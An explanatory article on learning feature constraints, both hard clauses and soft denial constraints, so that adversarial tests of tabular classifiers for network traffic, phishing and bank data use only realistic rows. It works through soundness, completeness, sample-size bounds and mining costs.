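# Learning feature constraints and data distributions from tabular data for adversarial testing

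## What makes a changed table row realistic

A tabular classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns a label to a row of a table. Each row is one record, such as a loan application, a network connection or a description of a web page, and each column holds one feature, which may be a number, a category or a yes-or-no flag. The classifier might label a connection as an attack or normal traffic, or a web page as phishing or legitimate. Hospitals, banks and security teams use such classifiers for decisions that other people have reasons to influence. An adversarial row is one that someone has deliberately changed so that the classifier mislabels it. Engineers also make adversarial rows to find out how easily a model fails before an attacker does.

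The usual definition of an adversarial example comes from work on images. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of 53 studies, defines it for a classifier f and an input x with true label y as an input x′ such that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y. The first condition keeps the change small and the second makes the prediction wrong. The review's example for tables is a fraud detector that stops flagging a transaction once its amount rises from 100 to 101 euros.

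Neither condition requires that x′ could exist. This omission matters little for images. Maxime Cordy, a researcher at the University of Luxembourg, explains in TechTalks' *The challenges of adversarial machine learning in constrained-feature applications* that any reasonably small change to an image gives another valid image, which looks the same to a person.

A changed table row can describe something that cannot exist. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from phishing detection, where two of the features are the percentage of a page's links that are empty and the percentage that lead to another site. In the changed row, the first is 100% and the second is 20%. Each value is a legal percentage, but no page can have both, because an empty link cannot also lead to another site. The same row has the value 0.5 in a column that records whether the page uses the mailto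 function, which can only be yes or no. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from networking, a row that describes a flow of UDP traffic but has TCP flags set. TCP and UDP are different protocols for carrying data, and UDP has no such flags. A system that screens its inputs could discard a row like this, so a classifier's mistake on it is poor evidence of risk.

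A tester can avoid impossible rows by changing the object a row describes, such as a web page, program or network flow, and recomputing the row from it. Researchers call the set of these objects the problem space. Cordy points out that problem-space attacks depend on transformations made for one kind of object, so they do not carry over to other domains, and that changing objects takes more computation than changing numbers. Ben-Tov and colleagues know of no problem-space technique that works across domains. A tester whose domain has no tool for changing objects must change the rows directly, and then needs another way to tell which rows could occur.

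### Structure constraints and relation constraints

The half-used mailto function breaks a structure constraint, which limits a single feature or its encoding. Structure constraints include types, ranges and lists of permitted categories. They also include the rule for one-hot encoding, a common way to present a category to a model. Each category gets its own binary column, and exactly one of these columns must hold a 1. The tester usually has these limits already, because whoever built the features had to choose them.

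Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, tested what happens when an attack ignores feature constraints. They trained a tree-based classifier of network traffic on two numerical and two categorical features, then attacked 1,000 rows with HopSkipJump, an image attack that needs only the model's predicted labels. The attack changed the classifier's label on 81.8% of the rows, but it produced values as high as 247,739 in the one-hot columns for connection state, where only 0 and 1 make sense. When a final repair step rounded the integer feature and kept only the largest entry of each one-hot group, the share of rows with changed labels fell to 42.9%.

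So nearly half of the apparent damage depended on broken encodings, but the classifier is still not safe. A2PM, an attack that bases its changes on patterns in the data, flipped the label on 89.2% of the rows when the categorical and integer columns were specified in advance. The drop to 42.9% applies only to HopSkipJump with a late repair step, and a tester who took that figure as the model's true weakness would badly underestimate it. Silva and colleagues also leave dependencies between features to later work, so even their repaired rows may contain impossible combinations of values.

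The phishing page's values of 100% and 20% break a relation constraint, which limits how the values of several features can combine. Some relation constraints are arithmetic. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a total debt that must equal mortgage debt plus credit-card debt, and *FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial risk models, mentions similar links among the fields of a loan record. Others limit which categories can occur together. In *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020) extracted a list of these combinations from a network dataset. UDP appears in the list with five services and a single connection flag, while TCP appears with dozens of services and several flags.

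Relation constraints are harder to obtain than structure constraints because usually nobody has written them down. They may be implicit in protocol standards, in accounting practice, or in the code that computed the features. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) distinguishes structure constraints, which come from feature engineering, from relation constraints, which are difficult to specify and have to be derived from the data. Of the 53 studies reviewed by Dyrmishi and colleagues, 38 respect structure constraints but only 28 deal with relations between features. Nineteen enforce those relations explicitly, 14 with rules the researchers wrote by hand and five with rules extracted automatically.

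Newer work still does not ensure that changed rows are realistic. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) turn the names of protocols, services and connection states in one network dataset into integers, rescale every column, and let their attacks move each feature by up to 0.3 standard deviations, which can leave a protocol code between two protocols. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which tests pretrained models that take labelled example rows as part of their input, leaves type, range and cross-feature constraints to future evaluations.

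Whether an attacker can change a feature is a separate question from whether the changed row is realistic. *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal* (Mathov, Levy and colleagues, 2020) gives a patient's blood type as an example. No attacker can alter it, but a row with a different blood type could still occur. Papers also differ in what they mean by "feasible". For Mathov and colleagues it means that the attack left such fixed features unchanged, for Dyrmishi and colleagues it also covers types, ranges and relations, and for Ben-Tov and colleagues it means that the row satisfies whatever constraint set the tester chose.

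### Sound and complete constraint sets

A valid row is one that could occur in the domain, whether or not it is common. Write V for the set of all valid rows. A learned constraint set T is a list of rules, or a region of feature space, that someone has inferred from data and uses to accept or reject rows. Write A(T) for the rows it accepts. Both Ben-Tov and colleagues and the 2021 paper by Sheatsley and colleagues judge T by two properties:

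- T is sound if it accepts only valid rows: A(T) ⊆ V. A set that falls short of this is too loose.
- T is complete if it accepts every valid row: V ⊆ A(T). A set that falls short of this is too strict.

If the set of constraints is too loose, the tester counts impossible rows as successful attacks, and the model looks weaker than it is. A set that is too strict makes the model look safer than it is, because the tester discards attacks that would have worked.

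A small example domain in the 2021 paper has two protocols and three services. SSH (remote login) runs only over TCP, NTP (clock synchronisation) only over UDP, and DNS (name lookup) over either. Four of the six protocol-service combinations are therefore valid.

| Constraint set | Combinations accepted | Sound? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | All six | No | Yes |
| SSH needs TCP | Five, one of them impossible | No | Yes |
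| SSH needs TCP; NTP needs UDP | The four valid ones | Yes | Yes |
| SSH needs TCP; NTP needs UDP; DNS needs UDP | Three of the four valid ones | Yes | No |
| DNS needs UDP | Five, two of them impossible | No | No |
| Reject everything | None | Yes | No |

The first and last lines are the trivial extremes. An empty list of rules is always complete, and a set that rejects everything is always sound, so the tester needs to know both properties to judge a set. Sheatsley and colleagues also describe a less obvious extreme, a set that accepts exactly the training rows. It is sound because all those rows occurred, but an attack restricted to it can succeed only by reaching a training row that the model already gets wrong, and the tester could have found those errors without an attack.

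In the miniature domain anyone can check the answer, but in a real one nobody has a list of V. A training table holds rows that did occur, so they are valid apart from recording errors. It holds no rows labeled "impossible", because nobody collects records of things that cannot happen. Constraints therefore have to be learned from examples of only one class, whereas a spam filter can be trained on both spam and ordinary mail.

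A single valid row that T rejects proves that T is too strict, but proving that T is too loose requires a row that T accepts and that someone knows is impossible. Valid rows alone can't prove this, however many there are.

Because the table contains no impossible rows, it's also unclear whether a missing combination cannot happen or just wasn't in the sample. A learner could produce the fourth line of the table above from a sample in which DNS never ran over TCP. In their 2020 paper, Sheatsley and colleagues admit that their method may learn constraints of this sort, which reflect what the dataset lacks rather than what the domain forbids. A plausible example from their network data is the rule that allows the NetBIOS name and datagram services only under TCP, although both ordinarily run over UDP. The software that built the dataset may have put the UDP traffic under another name, in which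 case the rule would hold for these rows, but the rows alone aren't enough to tell.

Both main families of rule learning have this problem, because they have to guess rules from what is absent from the data. Valiant's algorithm keeps only rules that no training row breaks. Denial constraints forbid certain comparisons between two rows from all being true at once, and the algorithms that mine them can tolerate a few exceptions.

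Published rates of impossible rows have the same uncertainty. The 2021 paper reports that up to 82% of the adversarial rows from projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that follows the model's gradients, broke the learned constraints. That result, on neural networks of the time, was a fair warning about attacks borrowed from images. But the figure measures the share of rows outside A(T), not outside V, so it may include some possible rows and miss some impossible ones.

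### Possible and likely

In this field, "realistic" can mean either possible or likely, and papers often don't distinguish the two. A row is either possible or not, depending on whether it follows the rules, but its likelihood is a matter of degree and depends on how real rows are distributed.

Mathov and colleagues formalize the second meaning. They call a changed row x′ consistent if P(X = x′ | y) > ε, where y is the original label and ε is a threshold the tester picks. Because the probability depends on the label, the same row can be consistent for one label but not another. Their two examples of inconsistency are a number of children that is not a whole number and a year of birth later than the year of death. Both are impossible, but the definition treats them as improbable, just as it treats a rare but genuine row. *Feature Importance Guided Attack* (2021) combines the two meanings by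 defining inconsistent rows as those that "would not or could not occur".

A probability threshold can reject valid rows and accept impossible ones. A ninety-year-old who works sixty hours a week is a valid row in a table of incomes, but a strict enough threshold will reject it. A loan record whose total debt is one euro more than the sum of its parts is impossible, but it is so close to thousands of real records that a threshold on a smooth estimate of the distribution will probably accept it. Tightening the threshold to catch the loan record makes it more likely to reject the valid income row.

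Which meaning of "realistic" a test should use depends on what checks stand between the attacker and the model. Dyrmishi and colleagues distinguish feasibility from plausibility, and describe a credit application whose stated income no longer fits the applicant's employment status. A reviewer could well stop it, even if it breaks no firm rule. They also report that Kireev and colleagues disagree, arguing that perceptible changes can still be effective and that requiring plausibility needlessly narrows the attacks a tester considers. That seems right if nobody screens for odd rows, because a rare row then works as well for the attacker as a common one. But an impossible row is useless to an attacker who has to produce the real object it describes. In the review, 44 studies consider feasibility and 11 consider plausibility.

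### What the tester needs

A tester needs at least a sample of rows, the type and encoding of each feature, and access to the model. Ben-Tov and colleagues assume all three, and they also assume the attacker knows the model's internals, because their attack follows gradients. Tree-based models have no gradients, so a tester must send them rows and work from the labels or scores they return.

A few rules that people wrote and know to hold, which some papers call golden constraints, help a tester estimate whether a learned set of constraints is too loose. The training table lacks impossible rows, but the tester can make some by breaking one of these rules on purpose, then check whether the learned constraints wrongly accept them.

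Four public datasets recur in the experiments. NSL-KDD, a reduced version of a 1999 collection of network connections, has 125,973 training rows and 22,544 test rows that cover normal traffic and four kinds of attack. The phishing dataset describes 5,000 phishing pages and 5,000 legitimate ones with 48 features, of which the constraint studies generally keep ten. Bank marketing has about 45,000 rows, each recording whether a client bought a bank's service, and about 5,200 clients did. Adult has about 32,500 rows that describe people by features such as age and occupation. The classifier must predict whether a person's income exceeds a set threshold, and about 8,000 of the people have incomes above it.

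## Learning rules that every training row obeys

In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant described a learning algorithm that starts with every rule it can express, goes through the training table one row at a time, and deletes each rule that the current row breaks. The remaining rules form the learned constraint set T. In their 2021 paper, Sheatsley and colleagues adapted this algorithm to tables with categories and numbers, then attacked classifiers while obeying the rules it produced. These are all hard rules, since a single exception in the training table removes a rule.

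Each rule is a clause, which is a list of conditions joined by "or". A row satisfies a clause if at least one condition holds, and T accepts a row that satisfies every clause. Two yes-or-no features a and b give four clauses: "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or b", and "not a or not b". Suppose the table has two rows, one with both features off and one with both on. The first row breaks "a or b", and the second breaks "not a or not b". The other two clauses hold for both rows, and together they require a and b to match. Two rows are weak evidence for that requirement, but the algorithm keeps every clause that no row breaks, regardless of how much evidence supports it.

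### Categories and numbers

Most columns hold more than a yes or a no, so Sheatsley and colleagues write each condition, or literal, as a set of permitted values. A clause over d features has one literal for each of them:

(x₁ ∈ S₁) ∨ (x₂ ∈ S₂) ∨ … ∨ (x_d ∈ S_d)

Each set Sᵢ contains at least one value of feature i and leaves out at least one. A literal that listed every value would be true of any row, so its clause would rule out no rows. Each way of choosing one such set per feature gives a candidate clause. The elimination step stays the same, except that it now looks up each value in a set.

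Numerical columns need one more step, because a column of packet rates can have almost as many distinct values as the table has rows. Sheatsley and colleagues sort the values into bins with OPTICS, a clustering algorithm that groups values by density and does not need the number of groups set in advance. A literal can then permit a set of ranges, such as 0.25 ≤ x < 0.50 or 0.75 ≤ x < 1.00. The researchers cite packet sizes as a case where the gaps between clusters are informative, since Internet packets tend to be either small or large. But medium-sized packets are possible, so a rule that forbids the gap would exclude values that are merely rare.

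Bins also make the rules coarse, because T treats all values in a bin alike. On NSL-KDD, OPTICS found 18 clusters across the features. Nine of the 11 columns in that experiment are numerical, so each of those has about two bins on average. Such rules can relate a high error rate to a low byte count, but they cannot express an equation, such as total debt equaling the sum of its parts. Ben-Tov and colleagues, who wrote their own version of the clause learner as a baseline, point out that it misses any dependency inside a bin, which could matter for attacks that make small changes. They also replaced OPTICS with k-means because k-means performed better, although it needs the number of bins in advance. They used four bins per continuous column on bank marketing and Adult, and six on the phishing data.

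### Empty boxes

A row breaks a clause only if every literal fails, meaning that xᵢ lies outside Sᵢ for every feature i. The rows that break the clause fill a box in feature space, whose side along feature i consists of the values missing from Sᵢ. Valiant's algorithm keeps the clause if this box contains no training row, so the learned clauses together rule out the empty boxes.

The size of the boxes depends on a parameter k, the largest number of values that a literal may contain. If a feature has n values and a literal contains k of them, the box's side along that feature covers the remaining n − k values. A larger k allows smaller boxes, down to a single combination of values at k = n − 1.

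An appendix to the 2021 paper works this out on a four-by-four grid. One feature takes the values A to D and the other takes 1 to 4, and the table contains only the combinations A4, B4, C4 and D1. The results for literals with exactly k values are:

| k | Size of each box | Candidate clauses | Clauses that survive | Combinations forbidden | Combinations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 3 | 16 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
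| 2 | 2 × 2 | 36 | 12 | 11 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 × 1 | 16 | 12 | 12 | 4 |

At k = 1 the only clause that survives is "D or 4", which forbids every combination of A, B or C with 1, 2 or 3. It accepts the four combinations in the table and also D2, D3 and D4, which have not been observed. At k = 2 the boxes are small enough for clauses to forbid D2 and D3 as well. At k = 3 each box holds one combination, so every unobserved combination gets its own clause and T accepts only the combinations in the table.

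Raising k can never make T more permissive. If a row lies in an empty box, removing one value other than the row's own from each side leaves a smaller box that is still empty and still contains the row. Any row forbidden at k is therefore forbidden at k + 1, as long as the boxes have room to shrink. Sheatsley and colleagues prove this in general and use it to justify setting k = 1 in all their experiments, because they wanted to study the attacker with the most freedom that this family of rules allows.

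### Protocols and services

The paper explains the method with the protocols and services from the miniature domain in the previous section. The table contains TCP-SSH, TCP-DNS, UDP-DNS and UDP-NTP, and the aim is to learn that SSH needs TCP and NTP needs UDP.

The protocol feature has two values, so its literal can include only one of them. The service feature has three, so its literal can include one or two. When the service literal includes two services, there are six possible clauses, each forbidding exactly one of the six combinations. Four combinations appear in the data, which eliminates the four clauses that forbid them. The remaining two are "TCP, or a service in {DNS, NTP}", which forbids UDP-SSH, and "UDP, or a service in {SSH, DNS}", which forbids TCP-NTP. These are the clauses the paper reports, and they match the intended rules exactly.

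With k = 1 the service literal can name only one service. There are again six clauses, but each now forbids two combinations at once:

| Clause | Combinations it forbids | Observed row that deletes it |
|---|---|---|
| TCP or SSH | UDP-DNS, UDP-NTP | UDP-DNS |
| TCP or DNS | UDP-SSH, UDP-NTP | UDP-NTP |
| TCP or NTP | UDP-SSH, UDP-DNS | UDP-DNS |
| UDP or SSH | TCP-DNS, TCP-NTP | TCP-DNS |
| UDP or DNS | TCP-SSH, TCP-NTP | TCP-SSH |
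| UDP or NTP | TCP-SSH, TCP-DNS | TCP-SSH |

No clause remains, so T accepts all six combinations, including UDP-SSH. The impossible combinations are still absent from the table, but every available box that contains one also contains a combination that did occur. With the setting used in the experiments, the method therefore cannot learn the rules in the example used to explain it.

How loose k = 1 is depends on how many values each column has. If a column has only two values, a box with k = 1 covers only one of them, which is as thin as a box can be. If every column has two values, k = 1 is both the smallest and the largest setting, and T accepts only combinations that occur in the data. The experiments were fairly close to that case. After binning, the 11 NSL-KDD columns allow about 10,000 combinations and the ten phishing columns about 8,400, so a typical column had two or three values.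 The remaining looseness came from the width of the bins and from columns with many categories, such as the connection flag, where a box with k = 1 has to cover every flag but one.

A tester who reuses the method therefore can't tell from k alone how strict it is. Splitting a numerical column into more bins separates its values more finely, but it also makes the boxes at k = 1 longer relative to the bins, so an impossible row is more likely to share its box with a real one.

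### When the learned set is sound or complete

Suppose some set of the candidate clauses describes the valid rows exactly. No valid row breaks any of these clauses, so no training row does either, and the algorithm never deletes them. T therefore contains the whole set, perhaps along with other clauses, so it is sound (it accepts only valid rows) however few rows the table has.

The argument requires a list of candidates that can describe the domain. If literals may have any size, the list can describe any set of combinations, and T is always sound because it accepts only combinations that appear in the training rows. Sheatsley and colleagues present soundness as a property of their approach and note that a smaller k weakens it. In the protocol domain, candidates with two services per literal are sufficient, but the k = 1 set allows only one and therefore accepts UDP-SSH. The guarantee covers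 a setting that memorizes the table, but the experiments use a different setting. On bank marketing, Ben-Tov and colleagues later measured a soundness of only 7.9% for the clauses they mined with k = 1.

Binning weakens the guarantee further because the proof applies to combinations of bins. A row with impossible numbers can fall into the same bins as a real row, and T will then accept it at any k.

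T is complete only if none of its clauses forbids a valid row. The algorithm deletes such a clause only if the table has a row in the clause's box. At the largest k, every box holds one combination, so T is complete only if every valid combination appears in the training data. Sheatsley and colleagues draw this conclusion and add that practical tables never meet the condition. A smaller k relaxes it because one row is enough to delete every clause whose box contains it. This can allow combinations that are not in the table, as happened with D2, D3 and D4 on the grid, but the table must still have a row in the box of each mistaken clause.

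The protocol example may contain a mistaken clause. The learned set forbids TCP-NTP, but an appendix to the same paper gives NTP as an example of a service that can use both protocols. If the appendix is right, the seemingly perfect set is too strict, and a single TCP-NTP row in the table would have corrected it.

### How many rows are enough

Learning theory gives a worst-case answer for any learner that, like this one, always returns a set consistent with its training data. Call a constraint set bad if it rejects more than a share ε of valid rows, counting each row as often as it occurs. A bad set accepts one random row with probability at most 1 − ε, so it accepts m independent rows with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). With N candidate clauses there are 2^N sets that the algorithm could return. The chance that any bad one accepts the whole table is then at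 most 2^N · e^(−εm). Keeping this below δ requires

m ≥ (1/ε)(N ln 2 + ln(1/δ))

For the phishing data, N is about 8,400. To be 95% sure (δ = 0.05) that T rejects at most 1% of valid rows (ε = 0.01), a tester needs about 582,500 independent rows, but the dataset has 10,000.

Sheatsley and colleagues measured the rejection rate directly by learning clauses only from the training part of each dataset and applying them to the test part. T rejected 401 test rows (1.7%) on NSL-KDD and 14 (0.45%) on the phishing data. The phishing figures imply about 3,100 test rows and so about 6,900 training rows, for which the formula gives an upper bound of 84% on the share of valid rows that T rejects. For NSL-KDD, with 125,973 training rows and about 10,000 candidates, the bound is 5.5%, provided the rows are independent and the new ones come from the same source. Connections recorded on one network are unlikely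 to be independent.

The gap is so wide on the phishing data because the formula allows for the worst-case distribution of rows, whereas real rows are concentrated in a few combinations of bins. Once a combination has appeared in training, T accepts every later row that falls in it. NSL-KDD has more than ten times as many training rows as possible combinations, so most test rows probably fell in a combination already seen in training.

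A tester can also estimate the rejection rate without a separate test set. If the tester removes one row from the table and reruns the algorithm, the new T rejects the removed row only if that row was the sole counterexample to some clause. The share of such rows in the training table therefore estimates how often T will reject a new valid row.

Low rejection rates on test rows are good evidence that T rarely rejects ordinary rows, but weaker evidence about how it treats adversarial ones. An attack moves rows towards wherever the classifier errs, which may be a sparse part of the table where the training data has few counterexamples and many mistaken clauses therefore remain in T. A set that wrongly rejects 1.7% of ordinary connections could wrongly reject a much larger share of possible adversarial rows. For the same reason, the k = 1 attacker in these experiments is the least restricted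 only compared with attackers under larger values of k. An attacker who knew the real limits could use rows that the k = 1 set forbids.

### Clauses learned and the cost of mining them

From the full data, Sheatsley and colleagues learned 5,330 clauses on NSL-KDD, a little over half of the candidates, and 1,995 on the phishing pages, just under a quarter. The training parts alone gave more, 5,874 and 2,143, because fewer rows refute fewer clauses. A few unusual rows can change a set of hard rules considerably. If the bins were the same in both runs, the test rows removed 544 clauses on NSL-KDD and 148 on the phishing data, where just 14 rows removed all 148.

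The algorithm compares every row with every clause it has not yet ruled out, so its running time grows with the number of rows multiplied by the number of candidates. At k = 1, the number of candidates is the product of the numbers of values in all the columns. Doubling the rows doubles the work, and so does adding one column with two values. Sheatsley and colleagues timed the algorithm on three datasets and estimated its running time on two more. CICDDoS2019 holds traffic from denial-of-service attacks, DREBIN describes Android apps, and a9a is a version of the Adult data.

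| Dataset | Rows | Candidate clauses at k = 1 | Time to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 10,000 | 8,400 | 7 seconds |
| NSL-KDD | 150,000 | 10,000 | 3 minutes |
| CICDDoS2019 | 2.5 million | 13,000 | 76 minutes |
| DREBIN | 120,000 | 560,000 | 2.2 hours (estimate) |
| a9a | 46,000 | 7.6 million | 11 hours (estimate) |

These times exclude the binning, which took far longer. Their OPTICS runs compared every pair of values in a column, and the complete process took just over three days for NSL-KDD and about a day for the phishing data. A sample would probably have been enough, since OPTICS consistently recovered 16 of the 18 clusters from random samples of 1% of the NSL-KDD training rows.

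The candidate counts in the table are manageable only because Sheatsley and colleagues first cut NSL-KDD from 41 features to 11 and the phishing data from 48 to 10, following earlier studies of which features are most informative. With all 41 NSL-KDD features, even if each had only two values, there would be about 2.2 trillion candidates. At the speed they measured, checking those against the NSL-KDD rows would take more than a thousand years.

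Dropping columns also lowered the accuracy of their NSL-KDD classifier from 77% to 70%, which they call a minor effect, while the phishing classifier stayed above 94%. A tester usually can't choose which columns a deployed model uses, and rules over the 11 remaining columns cannot detect a contradiction that involves any of the 30 dropped ones. The 11 include the connection flag, the byte counts and several error rates, but neither the protocol nor the service, so this experiment could not have produced the rule that SSH needs TCP at any k.

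Larger values of k take much longer to run. A column with four values has four literals at k = 1, but 14 if literals of every permitted size are included. Ten such columns give about a million candidates in the first case and 289 billion in the second. With 10,000 rows, the running time rises from about 19 minutes to about ten years. Ben-Tov and colleagues judged every setting other than k = 1 impractical for this reason. The setting that memorizes the table is an exception, but a tester who wants that can store the binned rows and look up each new one.

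Later rule learners for network data can express more kinds of rules, but they are still slow to find long ones. NetNomos, the system described in *Making Logic a First-Class Citizen in Generative ML for Networking* (2025), recovered nearly all the rules in its benchmarks, missing two on Netflix and six on MAWI. All eight were long protocol rules that it could express but was too slow to find.

### Checking clauses by hand

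T is hard to read because it has thousands of clauses, each with a literal for every column. Sheatsley and colleagues checked it by writing rows that should be impossible and seeing whether T rejected them. One query tested connections that the other side refused, which NSL-KDD marks with the flag REJ. The dataset counts bytes only after the opening handshake, so a refused connection should have none, and T rejected rows where it had some. Another query tested "land" packets, whose source and destination have the same address and port. These packets never get a reply, and T rejected rows where they did.

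Both checks count in the method's favour, since one limit follows from the protocol and the way the dataset measures bytes, and the other is known to network experts. But two successful queries are little evidence of how many impossible rows T would let through. They also don't show that T contains the rule as a person would state it. At k = 1, any box that contains the flag REJ must also contain all the other flags except one. T can reject a refused connection with bytes only if that larger box is empty, so the rejection also depends on which rows the table lacks for the other flags.

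The same inspection also found a rule that connections with handshake errors to a particular service were always spread over several destinations. In the dataset, this pattern came almost entirely from probe attacks, in which an attacker contacts many machines to find out which services they run. Sheatsley and colleagues consider the rule sensible because it matches how probes work.

The rule is a liability in a robustness test because it describes a habit of the attackers who happened to be in the data. TCP allows someone to cause the same errors against one machine. T would reject that row, so the tester would discard an attack that anyone could carry out. A domain expert has to find such rules, and could start with the clauses that reject the largest number of successful adversarial rows, because a mistaken one among those distorts the result most.

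### When the domain changes

What counts as a valid row can also change over time. If a service adds or drops a protocol, clauses learned from last year's traffic may no longer match the network. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest watching the share of incoming rows that T rejects and treating a rise as a sign of drift. The 1.7% and 0.45% measured on the test sets would serve as baselines. A rise can have other causes, such as an attack or a valid combination missing from the training data, so someone has to look at the rejected rows before changing the rules.

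If a combination has newly become possible, the rules are easy to update. The elimination step runs once over the new rows and deletes the clauses they break, without revisiting the old data. Updating the rules is harder when a combination stops being possible. If a service drops support for a protocol, for example, a clause that used to be false becomes true, but the elimination step has already deleted that clause and cannot restore it.

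Running the whole algorithm again on recent data would restore the clause, but it would mean repeating all the mining. Sheatsley and colleagues propose an alternative that takes less computation, which is to record which clauses each training row breaks. When an expert decides that a row is out of date, the tester restores the clauses it broke, unless a current row also breaks them. They describe this procedure but report no test of it, and the record could be large. At k = 1, the number of clauses one row breaks is the product of n − 1 over all the columns, where n is the number of values in each column. With ten columns of four values each, one row breaks 59,049 clauses.

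A recording error does the same damage as an outdated row. Valiant's algorithm assumes that the table has no mistakes, so it deletes every true clause that even one impossible row breaks, and it never restores those clauses, however many correct rows it sees. This is one reason Ben-Tov and colleagues give for preferring rules that a small share of the data may break.

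## Learning rules that tolerate exceptions

A soft rule is a mined rule that a small, stated share of the data may break. *Fast Approximate Denial Constraint Discovery* (Xiao, Tan and colleagues, 2022) shows the need for such rules with a table that lists two apples, two bananas and a cabbage, each with its type. One apple has the type "vegetable", probably by mistake. Rows with the same item should have the same type, but an algorithm that mines only hard rules has to drop this rule because the two apples have different types.

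The miner then finds narrower rules that happen to leave out the two apples. One of them requires rows with the same item to have the same type only if they also share a number in an unrelated column. The apples have different numbers there, so no pair of rows breaks the rule. *Approximate Denial Constraints* (Livshits, Heidari and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example from a table of tax payments. Within a state, people with higher incomes should pay more tax, but two pairs of people break this rule. Exact mining keeps it only with extra conditions, for instance that nobody involved is called Julia or lives in Illinois. A bad row therefore makes the tester lose a useful rule and adds rules that reflect accidents of the table.

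A soft miner counts the exceptions to a rule and keeps the rule if they stay within a set tolerance. Five rows make 20 ordered pairs, and the apples account for two exceptions, so a tolerance of 10% keeps the grocery rule. Larger tables can use a much lower tolerance. Ben-Tov and colleagues had about 39,000 training rows from the bank marketing data. If one of those rows conflicted with every other row, the conflicts would make up only 0.005% of the pairs.

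### Denial constraints

The soft rules that Ben-Tov and colleagues mine are denial constraints, which database researchers use to find errors in stored records. A denial constraint lists comparisons between two rows that cannot all hold together. Each comparison, or predicate, relates a value in row t to a value in row s:

t.A op s.B, where op is one of =, ≠, <, ≤, >, ≥

A denial constraint with m predicates then has the form

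for all rows t ≠ s: ¬(p₁ ∧ p₂ ∧ … ∧ p_m)

A pair of rows breaks the constraint if it satisfies every predicate in the brackets. Pairs are ordered, so a table of n rows has n(n − 1) of them. Predicates can compare numbers with all six operators, but categories only with = and ≠.

In 2013 Chu, Ilyas and Papotti, in *Discovering Denial Constraints*, published the first algorithm for mining these rules from data. One of their examples is that nobody earns less than another person in the same state and also pays a higher tax rate:

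¬(t.state = s.state ∧ t.salary < s.salary ∧ t.rate > s.rate)

Several older kinds of database rule are special cases. The constraint ¬(t.id = s.id) makes an identifier unique, and ¬(t.zip = s.zip ∧ t.state ≠ s.state) means that a zip code determines the state. Chu and colleagues also allow a predicate to compare a value with a constant, which lets them write that anyone who lives in Denver lives in Colorado. Other predicates compare two columns of the same row, as in the rule that a tax exemption cannot exceed the salary.

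Database researchers use these rules for data cleaning, where someone can check a record that breaks a rule and decide whether it is wrong. A rule with genuine exceptions is therefore still useful to them, and Livshits and colleagues even recommend such rules for spotting outliers. But a tester who discards every row that breaks a rule treats unusual rows as impossible. For example, one of the rules that Ben-Tov and colleagues use as a reference for the bank data requires every student to be single and at most 35 years old. The rule holds for 99.8% of the rows, but a tester who enforced it would discard a valid row for a 40-year-old student.

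### Finding the rules

Ben-Tov and colleagues mine their rules with FastADC, which Xiao and colleagues developed. They first choose the predicate space, the list of comparisons that a rule may contain. For a table with m columns, Chu and colleagues give the size of the full space as 6 · 2m · (2m − 1), or 2,772 predicates for the 11 columns of the bank data. Any subset of these predicates is a possible rule.

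Ben-Tov and colleagues compare a column only with itself, as in t.age < s.age. They argue that comparisons between different columns are mostly meaningless, and that FastADC's running time grows exponentially with the size of the predicate space. If the four categorical columns use two operators each and the seven others use six each, 50 predicates remain. A rule needs at most one comparison per column, which leaves about 67 million candidate rules.

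Checking every candidate against 1.5 billion pairs of rows would take too long. Miners in this family therefore go through the pairs once, record which predicates each pair satisfies, and count how many pairs share the same record. The result is called an evidence set. The following table of 100 invented bank clients illustrates this. The column "previous" is the number of times the bank contacted the client before the current campaign, and "poutcome" is the result of the campaign before it.

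| previous | poutcome | Clients |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unknown | 80 |
| 1 | failure | 7 |
| 1 | success | 3 |
| 2 | failure | 6 |
| 2 | success | 3 |
| 9 | failure | 1 |

With only = and ≠, the 9,900 ordered pairs fall into four groups:

| Comparison of previous | Comparison of poutcome | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| = | = | 6,404 |
| = | ≠ | 78 |
| ≠ | = | 128 |
| ≠ | ≠ | 3,290 |

The miner can now count the pairs that break a rule without going back to the client data. The rule ¬(t.previous = s.previous ∧ t.poutcome ≠ s.poutcome) has 78 violations, or 0.79% of the pairs, so it passes at a tolerance of 1%. A rule with only one of these predicates would fail, since 6,482 pairs have equal values of previous and 3,368 have different values of poutcome.

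Building the evidence set is usually the slowest part, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of rows. FastADC speeds this up with a more compact intermediate structure, and Xiao and colleagues report that the whole program ran on average about eight times as fast as its two main predecessors. Livshits and colleagues instead mine a random sample of the rows. With 30% to 40% of the rows, they recovered most of the rules found in the full table and cut the running time by as much as 90%.

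These miners return only minimal rules. If a rule is within the tolerance, they leave out its longer versions, which are also within it because an extra predicate cannot add violations. This keeps the output manageable, but a short rule with exceptions can displace a longer one without any. In the invented table, the rule about previous and poutcome is false for clients with one or two earlier contacts. A third predicate might make it true, but at a tolerance of 1% the miner would never report the longer version.

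### One per cent of what?

Exceptions to a rule about pairs can be counted in several ways, and Livshits and colleagues compare three of them:

- the share of ordered pairs that break the rule
- the share of rows that belong to at least one such pair
- the smallest share of rows whose removal would leave no violations

Livshits and colleagues use a table of 15 taxpayers to show how much these measures can differ. One rule links income to tax within a state, and the other is that a zip code determines the state. The table below compares both with the rule for the invented bank clients. The figures for rows involved in the two tax rules come from counting rows in the taxpayer table.

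| Measure | Income and tax | Zip code and state | previous and poutcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that break the rule | 0.95% | 7.62% | 0.79% |
| Rows involved | 26.7% | 60% | 19% |
| Rows to remove | 13.3% | 6.67% | 6% |

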